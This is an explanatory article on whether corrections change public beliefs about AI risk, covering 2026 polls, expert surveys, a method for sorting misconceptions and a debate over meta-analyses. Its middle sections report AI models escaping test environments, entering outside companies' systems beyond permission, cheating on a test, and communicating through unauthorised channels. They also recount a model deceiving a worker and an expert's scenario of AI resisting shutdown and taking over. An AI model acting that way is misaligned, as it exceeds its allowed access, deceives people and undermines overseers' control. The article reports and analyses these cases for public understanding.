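# Does correcting public misconceptions about AI risk work?

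## Corrections, misconceptions and what the public believes about AI risk

A correction, or debunking, is a message telling people that a claim they have already encountered is false, and usually why. Fact-checkers, health agencies, scientists and journalists often publish corrections, and psychologists have long tested whether they change people's beliefs, by how much and for how long. Most of these experiments deal with health, politics, science and conspiracy theories. Few deal with the risks of artificial intelligence, which range from job losses and faked election material to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

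A misconception is a belief about a checkable matter that conflicts with the best available evidence. A minority view on an open question doesn't qualify, even if somebody would like to correct it, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is over which questions are still open.

### Beliefs, attitudes and policy views

People can hold beliefs, attitudes and policy views about the prospect of an AI system resisting shutdown. "Some AI models have already acted to prevent their own shutdown" is a belief, which is true or false, and test records can show which. "I am worried about losing control of AI" is an attitude, meaning a feeling or a judgement about how much something matters, and no test result can show it to be false. "Governments should make AI companies meet independent safety standards" is a policy view, which usually depends on beliefs and attitudes but also on things that have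 little to do with AI, such as how much a person trusts regulators.

Beliefs about AI, worry about it and support for regulating it often go together, but not always. Somebody may learn that models have resisted shutdown and not worry, because it happened in an artificial test. Somebody else may worry a great deal and still oppose regulation, because they worry more that a rival country will pull ahead. A correction can directly address only the belief, but many people who write corrections about AI care more about what they hope a change in belief will lead to, such as a calmer public or a stricter law. An experiment that measures only belief cannot show whether those effects will follow.

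### The vocabulary of corrections

To illustrate the other terms, suppose a post claims that a rogue chatbot cut the power to a city's hospitals last winter, when a storm actually brought down the lines. If the utility company publishes a statement blaming the storm after the rumour has spread, that statement is a correction. Inoculation, or prebunking, happens before people meet the rumour. It warns them that false stories of AI sabotage are going around, shows them a weakened example and refutes it, so that they recognise such stories later.

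A backfire effect occurs when a correction leaves people believing the false claim more than they would have without it. Suppose belief in the rumour, on a scale from 0 to 100, averages 20 among people who never saw the post, 60 among people who saw only the post, and 35 among people who saw the post and then the utility's statement. The statement has worked, though incompletely. It would have backfired only if the last figure were above 60. Experiments can measure how often that happens.

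The continued influence effect is people's continued reliance on a false claim in their reasoning after a credible correction. Readers accept that the storm did it, and will say so if asked, but still bring up the chatbot when discussing why hospitals need better generators. Durability is how long the effect of a correction or an inoculation lasts. A drop of 25 points measured five minutes after reading may have shrunk to 10 a month later, or may not have shrunk at all. All of these terms apply equally to false claims that play down AI risk, such as the claim that no AI model has ever deceived anybody.

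### Reading an effect size

One experiment asks people to rate a claim from 1 to 7, another from 0 to 100. To compare them, researchers convert the results into an effect size, most often the one they write as *d*:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average.

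If people rate their belief from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 25, a *d* of 0.39 is a difference of about 10 points (0.39 × 25 = 9.75). For example, if people who read an unrelated text average 60, people who read the correction average about 50. This is a small-to-medium effect by a common rule of thumb in psychology, which treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The two groups' ratings still overlap heavily. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who read the correction would be less convinced about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the correction had no effect.

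The same 10-point shift gives a smaller *d* when opinions are more spread out, so with a standard deviation of 35, *d* falls to 0.29. Because *d* is based on an average, it also doesn't show how many people changed their views. Everyone may have shifted by 10 points, or a fifth of the readers may have shifted by 50 while the rest ignored the message.

### What polls found in late 2026

Americans in the autumn of 2026 were, by most measures, worried about AI. The starkest numbers came from a September Politico poll of over 2,000 adults. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. Another 22% put the risk at very small or nil. The "moderate" answers are hard to interpret because the word could mean one chance in twenty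 to one respondent and one in three to another.

Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found similar concern, with 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll also illustrates the difference between beliefs, attitudes and policy views. Fifty-three percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which is a belief, though it is a forecast that nobody can check yet. The 73% who were concerned about human survival expressed an attitude. The 86% who supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, expressed a policy view. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% more about autonomous AI agents, so a general "fear of AI" may have little to do with machines escaping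 control.

The pace of AI development also bothers people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll of 2,140 adults, run from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Sixty-four percent said the pace was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said it was too slow. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported a similar share, 63%, answering "too quickly", but only 2% answered "too slowly" and 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's published answers leave almost no room for unsure respondents, so some of the people who said the pace was right or too slow may have had no firm opinion.

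Chapman University in California publishes a survey of fears each October. The 2026 edition, which polled 1,221 adults online in April, was the first with AI in the top ten. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, interpreted this as people fearing AI more than a loved one's terminal diagnosis, though he also advised against relying on the exact ranking.

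The headline claim that Americans fear AI more than a relative's illness is itself a small misconception about AI risk, and it is easy to check against the percentages that the Japanese site カラパイア (2026) gives in *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン*. Fear of AI harming politics stood at 51.9% and fear of a loved one falling seriously ill at 51.8%. In a sample of 1,221, that difference is about one person, and chance alone can move each figure by nearly three points. Fear of AI hurting the economy, at 49.7%, ranked below fear of a loved one's illness or death.

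How much public concern about AI has changed depends on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, almost unchanged from 50% a year earlier, though Pew asked before the public warnings from AI companies in September. Worry about AI ending humanity is becoming more politically divided. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%.

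Policy answers are the most sensitive to wording, so people can find one poll to show that a majority favours a pause and another to show that it doesn't. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify a pause in development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down.

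### What the polls leave out

Nearly all of these questions ask how people feel, what they expect or what they want, and very few have answers that can be checked today. Someone who is very concerned about extinction may understand current AI systems accurately, or may mistakenly believe that a chatbot already commands an army. Unconcerned respondents may have read the technical research and found it unconvincing, or may never have heard that models can deceive people. The poll records the same answer either way, so it cannot show how common misconceptions are.

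People's ratings of their own knowledge reflect their confidence more than what they know. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 14% of respondents felt they knew a great deal about AI and 19% felt they knew hardly anything.

A rare exception is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group worried about advanced AI. For each ability on a list, respondents said whether AI already had it, would gain it within some number of years, or never would. Out of 16 scored answers, 24% of respondents got at least 12 right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive humans, and fewer still its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown.

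This is much closer to a measure of misconceptions, but it has weaknesses. The researchers counted AI's "inability to experience genuine emotions" as something people correctly recognised, although philosophers and scientists still argue about how anyone would establish it. Answer keys for AI abilities also go out of date fast, and this one dates from autumn 2025. Still, the survey revealed a mismatch that self-ratings alone would miss. Of the top scorers, 45% described their own knowledge as basic, while people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge tended to hold views like those of the low scorers.

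### Correcting complacency and correcting alarm

Two groups of communicators have a stake in whether corrections work, and they want to move the public in opposite directions. One thinks people underrate the danger. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called on leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Landymore reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. For people of this mind the misconceptions worth correcting are the comforting ones, for instance that AI cannot deceive anybody, or that the warnings are only advertising. (In the Politico poll 26% thought AI leaders were issuing them as a marketing stunt.)

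The other group thinks the public is more afraid than the facts justify, or that acting on the fear would do too much harm. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* describes technology leaders trying to calm the most common fear, that AI will take people's jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage. His objection is about policy, and a person could share it without holding any false beliefs about AI. Company leaders who argue for either side also face a distrustful public, as 74% of adults told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in them.

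Each side can cite a correlation suggesting that people would agree with it if they knew the facts. In the Chapman survey, 46% of those who use AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never use it, which might suggest that familiarity calms people. Bryson Gillette found the reverse when it tested people's knowledge. Among high scorers, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

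The two findings are compatible, since people can use AI without knowing what it can do, and in Bryson Gillette's data high scorers used AI about as often as everyone else. But neither finding shows that information changed anybody's mind. Chapman's researchers could not tell whether using AI had reduced people's fear or less fearful people were more likely to use it. Bryson Gillette's high scorers were older, richer and more often college-educated, any of which might explain some of their caution. To find out what a correction does, researchers have to randomly assign some people to receive it and others not to, then compare what the two groups believe.

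## Deciding which beliefs about AI risk are misconceptions

Anyone who wants to run such an experiment, or just publish a correction, first has to pick a belief that is wrong. A call to the utility company is enough to check the rumour about the chatbot and the hospitals. Beliefs about AI risk are harder to check because they often mix a fact with a forecast, and the facts can change within weeks.

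### How to sort a belief

A workable procedure has four steps.

1. Write the belief as one sentence that evidence could contradict. "AI is out of control" is too vague to check. "An AI model has entered another company's computers without permission" is specific enough.
2. Date the sentence, because a claim about what AI has never done may be right in June and wrong in August.
3. Find the best evidence. For an event, that means records and statements from the people involved. For a claim about what experts think, it means surveys, since almost anybody can find one expert who agrees with them.
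4. Decide whether the belief is false, out of date, contested or a value judgement.

A false belief conflicts with the evidence, and an out-of-date belief used to fit the evidence but no longer does. A correction can address either. A claim is contested when people who know the evidence still disagree about it, often because it concerns the future or depends on a word that they define differently. A communicator can honestly do no more with a contested claim than report the range of expert opinion. Value judgements include the attitudes and policy views described earlier, which a correction cannot address directly.

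Deciding whether a claim is false or contested takes some judgement. One dissenting professor can't make a claim contested, or hardly anything would count as false, but a third of the specialists in a reasonable survey surely can. Nobody has fixed a threshold in between, and people who want to correct a belief will be tempted to set it wherever suits them.

Eight common beliefs come out as follows in early December 2026.

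| What people say | The belief as one sentence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only dangerous if it is conscious or evil | A system without consciousness or ill will cannot do serious harm | False |
| AI has never got out of the lab | No AI model has acted outside its test environment | Out of date since July 2026 |
| The models that got out wanted to be free | Models entered outside systems in order to escape human control | False, on the companies' evidence |
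| Experts agree that AI will wipe us out | Most AI researchers think extinction from AI is more likely than not | False |
| Experts know the danger is a hoax | Most AI researchers see no catastrophic risk worth their concern | False |
| We can always switch it off | People will be able to shut down any future AI system that misbehaves | Contested |
| Chatbots have no goals | Language models do not pursue goals | Contested |
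| Nobody should build superhuman AI | (No checkable version) | Value judgement |

### Reassurances that expired in the summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", so the best available evidence in June would have supported a writer who assured readers that nothing like it had ever happened.

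Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described more cases, in which three Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that case had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online.

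Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own, from January 2026. Anyone who wrote in spring 2026 that AI models had never acted outside their tests was therefore wrong, although nobody could have known this from public sources. "As of March 2026, no company has reported such a case" would have been a safer claim than "this has never happened".

A developer may also withdraw its explanation of an incident. In July Anthropic blamed its incidents more on operational mistakes than on any fault in the models. It said that the people running the tests had set them up badly, and that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. Forty-one days later, after a longer analysis, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing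 to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It classed both tendencies as misalignment, meaning that the models themselves had behaved in ways their developers did not want. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. A fact-checker who told worried readers in August that it was all a set-up error would have represented the company accurately, but would have had to correct that statement in September.

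The revised account doesn't support every fear, either. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between models. OpenAI's case was worse in one respect, because its models communicated with one another through unauthorised channels. Even so, OpenAI traced the break-in mainly to models trying to cheat on a test by finding the answers elsewhere. The belief that the models wanted to be free conflicts with both accounts. This evidence comes largely from companies investigating their own products, though Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to investigate its incidents.

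The incidents also count against the belief that AI must be conscious or malicious to be dangerous. Models that were trying to pass a test damaged organisations that had nothing to do with it. Whether such models have experiences is an open question, but the damage would have been the same either way. This misconception can make people too alarmed, because they fear a machine that hates humanity, or too relaxed, because they assume that software can't hate anyone and so can't do much harm.

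### What AI researchers think about extinction

The largest body of evidence on expert opinion comes from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises the 1,321 answers. The median was 5%. The average was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority with very high estimates, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The researchers therefore agreed neither that AI will cause extinction nor that it won't.

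Well-known experts' estimates are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people listed didn't all mean the same thing by catastrophe, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a journalist can easily find an expert who will say that the danger is negligible, or one who will say that we are nearly certain to die.

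The claim that experts regard the danger as a hoax is no better supported. President Trump has called warnings about rogue AI a hoax, as Benjamin Dow recounts in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form*. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The result shows that these experts took the risks seriously, but it is little evidence of whether they expected humanity to end.

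A University College London survey is more useful to people who think extinction gets too much attention. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 4,260 people, surveyed in the summer of 2024. The survey asked researchers which one thing about AI worried them most, and only 3% of those who answered that question named existential risk. 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. A team member wrote up the results as *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

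That title overstates the result. The 97% who did not name extinction would include a researcher who fears both fraud and extinction but named fraud. Only 4% named privacy, which does not mean that AI researchers are unconcerned about it. Because this survey measured priorities and the 2023 survey measured probabilities, the same person could consistently put the probability of extinction at 5% and worry more about misinformation.

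The two camps also dispute each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint, which experiments can test, that a focus on speculative scenarios distracts from present harms. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the 2023 survey, replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its method. The London survey has problems too, since the team could analyse responses from only about 4% of the 99,516 people it invited. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and researchers may have changed their minds since.

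Asking a chatbot is a poor way to check what experts think. Kauk put the extinction question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. Kauk suspects that the models' answers reflect what people have written, including published polls, and warns that they may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

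### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at the beliefs behind such estimates. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He asked 111 people who worked on machine learning or had graduate-level training in it how far they agreed with nine statements, six of which relate to the beliefs in this section. The last three columns of the table give average scores from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

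| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
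| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought we can always turn AI off also tended to think that it will have no goals of its own and that the risks are overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. The clusters overlap, though. Since 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

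Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For instance, 63% of respondents had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

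The data also fit other explanations. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read the safety literature, and safety researchers learn its vocabulary as part of their job. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about the engineering side of machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that their concern comes from a lack of technical knowledge. Field also gave everyone a short text to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and opinions barely changed. By then 87 people were left, spread over four texts, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

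The percentages don't describe the whole profession. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and the safety researchers' averages come from at most ten people, many of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the study. The survey still shows that experts disagree, and that the disagreement extends beyond a few people with unusual views. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one expert named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, while another named the belief that catastrophe is impossible. Another expert named the belief that people can turn off AIs that behave badly, which about a third of the sample held.

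The disagreement about the off switch is mostly about future systems. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind the Hugging Face incident, so the switch worked in at least that case, although the company's own alarm came about a week after the models had got in. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend, thinks a more capable system could make itself much harder to stop. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his argument that such a system could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against each other. The public might then be unable to tell whether an AI, a government or a company was causing the trouble. Nobody has observed a system resisting a shutdown this way or shown that it couldn't happen.

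Field also asked when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". The choice is a value judgement, though factual beliefs clearly bear on it. Respondents who said "never" averaged 1.8 on the off-switch statement, while those who said "soon" averaged 3.4. Even if they all agreed about the switch, some would accept a small risk of disaster in exchange for faster medical research and others would not.

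### Myth lists that settle open questions

Articles that debunk AI myths often list false claims alongside contested ones. *Debunking AI Myths* (2026), from the Norwegian machine-learning research centre Integreat, lists as a myth the belief that AI always knows the answer, which can be checked and is false. It also lists the contested claim that AI will take over the world. Daniel Kaiser, a doctoral fellow at the centre, calls AI "a tool like a hammer" and replies that AI systems "will not take over the world or cause human extinction" because they have no feelings, intrinsic goals or agency.

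Kaiser may turn out to be right, but his reply is a forecast, and experts are divided on the claim about goals that supports it. Readers aren't told this, and both myths have the same kind of heading and the same kind of confident rebuttal from a scientist.

The hammer comparison has also become harder to defend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the July events as evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Norman Lewis, who knew about the break-ins when he wrote spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), still argues that an AI system's "goals" are merely success conditions that engineers have specified, and that people, not machines, are to blame when it hacks something. His argument has some support, since Anthropic found that its models never stopped working on the exercises their testers had set. But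 much of the dispute is about what "goal" means. These models had goals if a goal is something a system keeps working towards and finds ways around obstacles to reach, but nobody has shown that they had goals in the sense of feeling a desire for something. A correction can avoid the word and say that nobody told the models to enter those companies' systems, and that they did so while pursuing a task people had given them.

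Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) starts with a correction that fits the procedure well. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told a story in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, fails a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, goes online to hire a human to solve it and falsely claims to be visually impaired. Amanda Gefter, who wrote the article, calls the story "wildly misleading" and cites the transcripts of the test. Harari's version is a claim about a particular event, so it can be checked against the transcripts. The article's subheading makes a much broader claim, that tales of AI developing the will to survive, commandeering resources and manipulating people "say more about us than they do about language models". One misreported anecdote can't establish that, and about half of Field's respondents expected drives for self-preservation to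 emerge in advanced systems.

The transcripts came from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and he has reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" and people could not stop them. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told an interviewer that the risk for the next year alone looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

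Christiano has spent years on the problem and was once head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, so his disagreement can't be dismissed by calling it a myth. But he is one person, and his estimate is far higher than what most researchers gave in 2023. An article that listed "AI takeover is unlikely" as a myth would make the same mistake as Integreat, in the opposite direction.

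People can also exaggerate Christiano's position. The subheading of Wells's article has him saying that AI "will probably kill most of us". In the passages that Wells quotes, Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below one half, so the subheading is stronger than the quotation. This is a false claim about what somebody said, which a correction can address.

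Integreat could correct its first entry without taking Christiano's side. It could say that AI systems have not taken over the world and that researchers disagree about whether future ones could. It could add that in a 2023 survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. This is less satisfying to read than a debunked myth, but Integreat would not have to retract it if either Kaiser or Christiano turned out to be right.

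## How far corrections move beliefs in general

Researchers have run many experiments on corrections about subjects other than AI. They summarise the results using meta-analysis, which converts each result into an effect size and averages them, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. The average effects range from 0.16 to more than 1, partly because the underlying experiments differ so much.

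### From 4 points to 30

The largest estimate comes from *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which pooled experiments with 6,878 participants. Corrections lowered belief in false claims by a *d* of 1.14 to 1.33, or about 30 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The false claims themselves had an even larger effect, 2.41 to 3.08, which would be 60 to 77 points. Few people change their minds that much about vaccines after reading one article, but participants can when an experiment uses an invented news story, such as a report of a fire. They know only what the experimenters tell them about the fire and have no reason to care who started it.

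Walter and Murphy's 2018 meta-analysis gave its average as a correlation, *r* = .35. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

which comes to 0.70 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.75.

For false claims about science, the average correction effect is 0.39, though it took a long argument to establish what that number means. The smallest estimate is for conspiracy theories. Stasielowicz's *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, published in the European Journal of Social Psychology, pooled 273 effect sizes from 56 samples with 27,996 people in total. The average was 0.16, with a 95% range of 0.12 to 0.20. (Stasielowicz used *g*, which is *d* with an adjustment for small samples.)

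| False claims about | Average effect | Points on a 0–100 scale | How often a corrected reader is less convinced than an uncorrected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects (2017) | 1.14 to 1.33 | 29 to 33 | 79 to 83 times in 100 |
| Mixed subjects (2018) | about 0.75 | 19 | 70 in 100 |
| Science | 0.39 | 10 | 61 in 100 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.16 | 4 | 55 in 100 |

The points are based on an assumed standard deviation of 25. The last column compares one randomly chosen person from each group, assuming that answers follow a bell curve.

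The conspiracy figure is low partly because it includes methods other than corrections, such as teaching general scepticism. Stasielowicz estimated that an intervention could exceed 0.3 if it fact-checked particular claims, tailored its content to the beliefs it targeted, and measured those beliefs with more than one question. But he rated 82% of the studies as at high risk of bias. People who read arguments against a conspiracy theory can guess what the researchers hope to find and may answer accordingly, which is one reason for that risk, according to Dolan (2026) in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*. Participants in almost any experiment on corrections could do the same.

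Corrections also seem to work much less well on false claims already in circulation than on those invented for experiments. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research suggesting that corrections of real-world claims may be 60% less effective than corrections of invented ones. Walter and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that the effects of political fact-checking became negligible as experiments came to resemble everyday life. But the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites fact-checks that worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

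Most people have heard about AI from films, the news and their own use of chatbots before they see any correction. In that respect, their beliefs are more like beliefs about vaccines than beliefs about a fictional fire. Going by the other subjects, correcting a misconception about AI risk is likely to shift beliefs by perhaps 5 to 10 points, and unlikely to shift them by 30.

### The argument over science misinformation

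In June 2023 Chan and Albarracín published *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, covering 74 research reports and 60,861 participants. They wrote in the abstract that attempts to debunk such misinformation were, "on average, not successful". The average *d* was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero (−0.06 to 0.43). In *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful* (2023), a news article about the study, Chan explained that people believed the misinformation as much after the debunking as before. She and Albarracín later found mistakes in how they had coded some effect sizes, and the average fell to 0.11.

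*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, compares this average to averaging the pounds a dieter has lost with the pounds still to lose. If someone wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5, we could credit the diet with the 5 pounds lost or fault it for the 5 that remain, but averaging +5 and −5 would wrongly imply that the diet had done nothing.

Chan and Albarracín had combined two measurements in much the same way. The correction effect is how much a correction lowers belief in a false claim from its level after exposure. Misinformation persistence is how much more people believe the claim after its correction than if they had never seen it. They gave persistence a minus sign and pooled the two into a "debunking effect".

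In the earlier example of the rumour about the chatbot and the hospitals, average belief is 20 without the post and 60 with it. The table gives four possible results for the utility company's statement.

| Belief after the correction | Correction effect | Persistence, with a minus sign | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no change) | 0 | −40 | −20 |
| 40 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| 35 | +25 | −15 | +5 |
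| 20 (rumour's effect gone) | +40 | 0 | +20 |

In the second row, the statement has undone half of the rumour's effect and the average is zero, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the correction failed. A correction that changes nothing scores −20, and one that lowers belief from 60 to 50 scores −10, even though it has helped.

When Simmons separated the two measurements in the revised data, he got a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39. Chan and Albarracín used a different statistical model and got 0.39 and 0.34, with a confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.50 for the correction effect. The pooled average was slightly positive largely because other researchers had chosen to measure correction more often than persistence. Simmons calculated that it would have been about 0.05 with equal numbers of each.

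Four months after Simmons's post, *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) made the same objection in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. It attributed the null result to "the inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types".

### What Chan and Albarracín replied

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended pooling the correction effect and persistence. They had designed the project to find out what makes corrections work better or worse, and needed as many results as possible to do so. Only 28% of the experiments provided both measurements, while 45% provided only the correction effect and 27% only persistence, so restricting the analysis to one measurement would have discarded much of the data. In their response to Simmons, they added that they had not technically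 averaged the two, because they had used multivariate methods. This made little difference in practice, since Simmons found that a simple average also gives 0.11.

They also defended their use of the word "debunking", which they define as "falsifying a misconception rather than simply reducing belief in it". By that standard, a rumour that keeps 15 of its 40 points has not been debunked. This is a fair point about what people hope a correction will do, and Chan and Albarracín add that a small reduction in belief may be too little to change attitudes or behaviour. But the pooled average doesn't measure debunking in their sense either. Persistence, taken alone, does measure it, and shows that corrections don't remove a false belief completely. By the pooled average, a correction succeeds once it has undone more than half of the rumour's effect, a standard that neither side argued for.

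Chan and Albarracín's strongest argument concerns publication bias. Researchers look for it with a funnel plot, a chart of each study's effect size against its precision. Small studies vary widely by chance, so their results should spread evenly on both sides of the average. The chart of correction effects was missing weak results, which may mean that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish the ones that fail. The chart of persistence effects had a gap at the other end, perhaps because researchers who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little of the false belief survived. The chart looked more even when Chan and Albarracín combined the two sets.

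Studies may still be missing even if the chart looks even, though, because the gaps in two lopsided sets can offset each other. If the bias is real, 0.39 is probably too high, and so is the persistence figure. The amount of bias is uncertain. *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* (Hu, Lu and Yang, 2025) reproduced the main results from the original data but found less sign of publication bias, and whether the effect was statistically significant depended on the method used.

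The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone had been misled. Butler and colleagues examined 52 papers that cited the meta-analysis and judged that 18 presented it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín checked the same papers and accepted only six. They left out several for citing the debunking effect rather than the correction effect. One of these says that debunking is "rarely effective at best", which most readers would take to mean that corrections don't work. Another, a 2025 book chapter that Albarracín co-wrote, mentions "the effect of the correction, which did not achieve statistical significance".

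The confusion is understandable because the term "debunking effect" had changed meaning. In the 2017 meta-analysis, which Chan and Albarracín also worked on, it meant what they later called the correction effect. The 1.14 figure is therefore comparable to 0.39, not 0.19, and setting it beside 0.19 doesn't show that science corrections fail. The difference between 1.14 and 0.39 still suggests that false claims about science are harder to correct, as the 2023 paper concluded.

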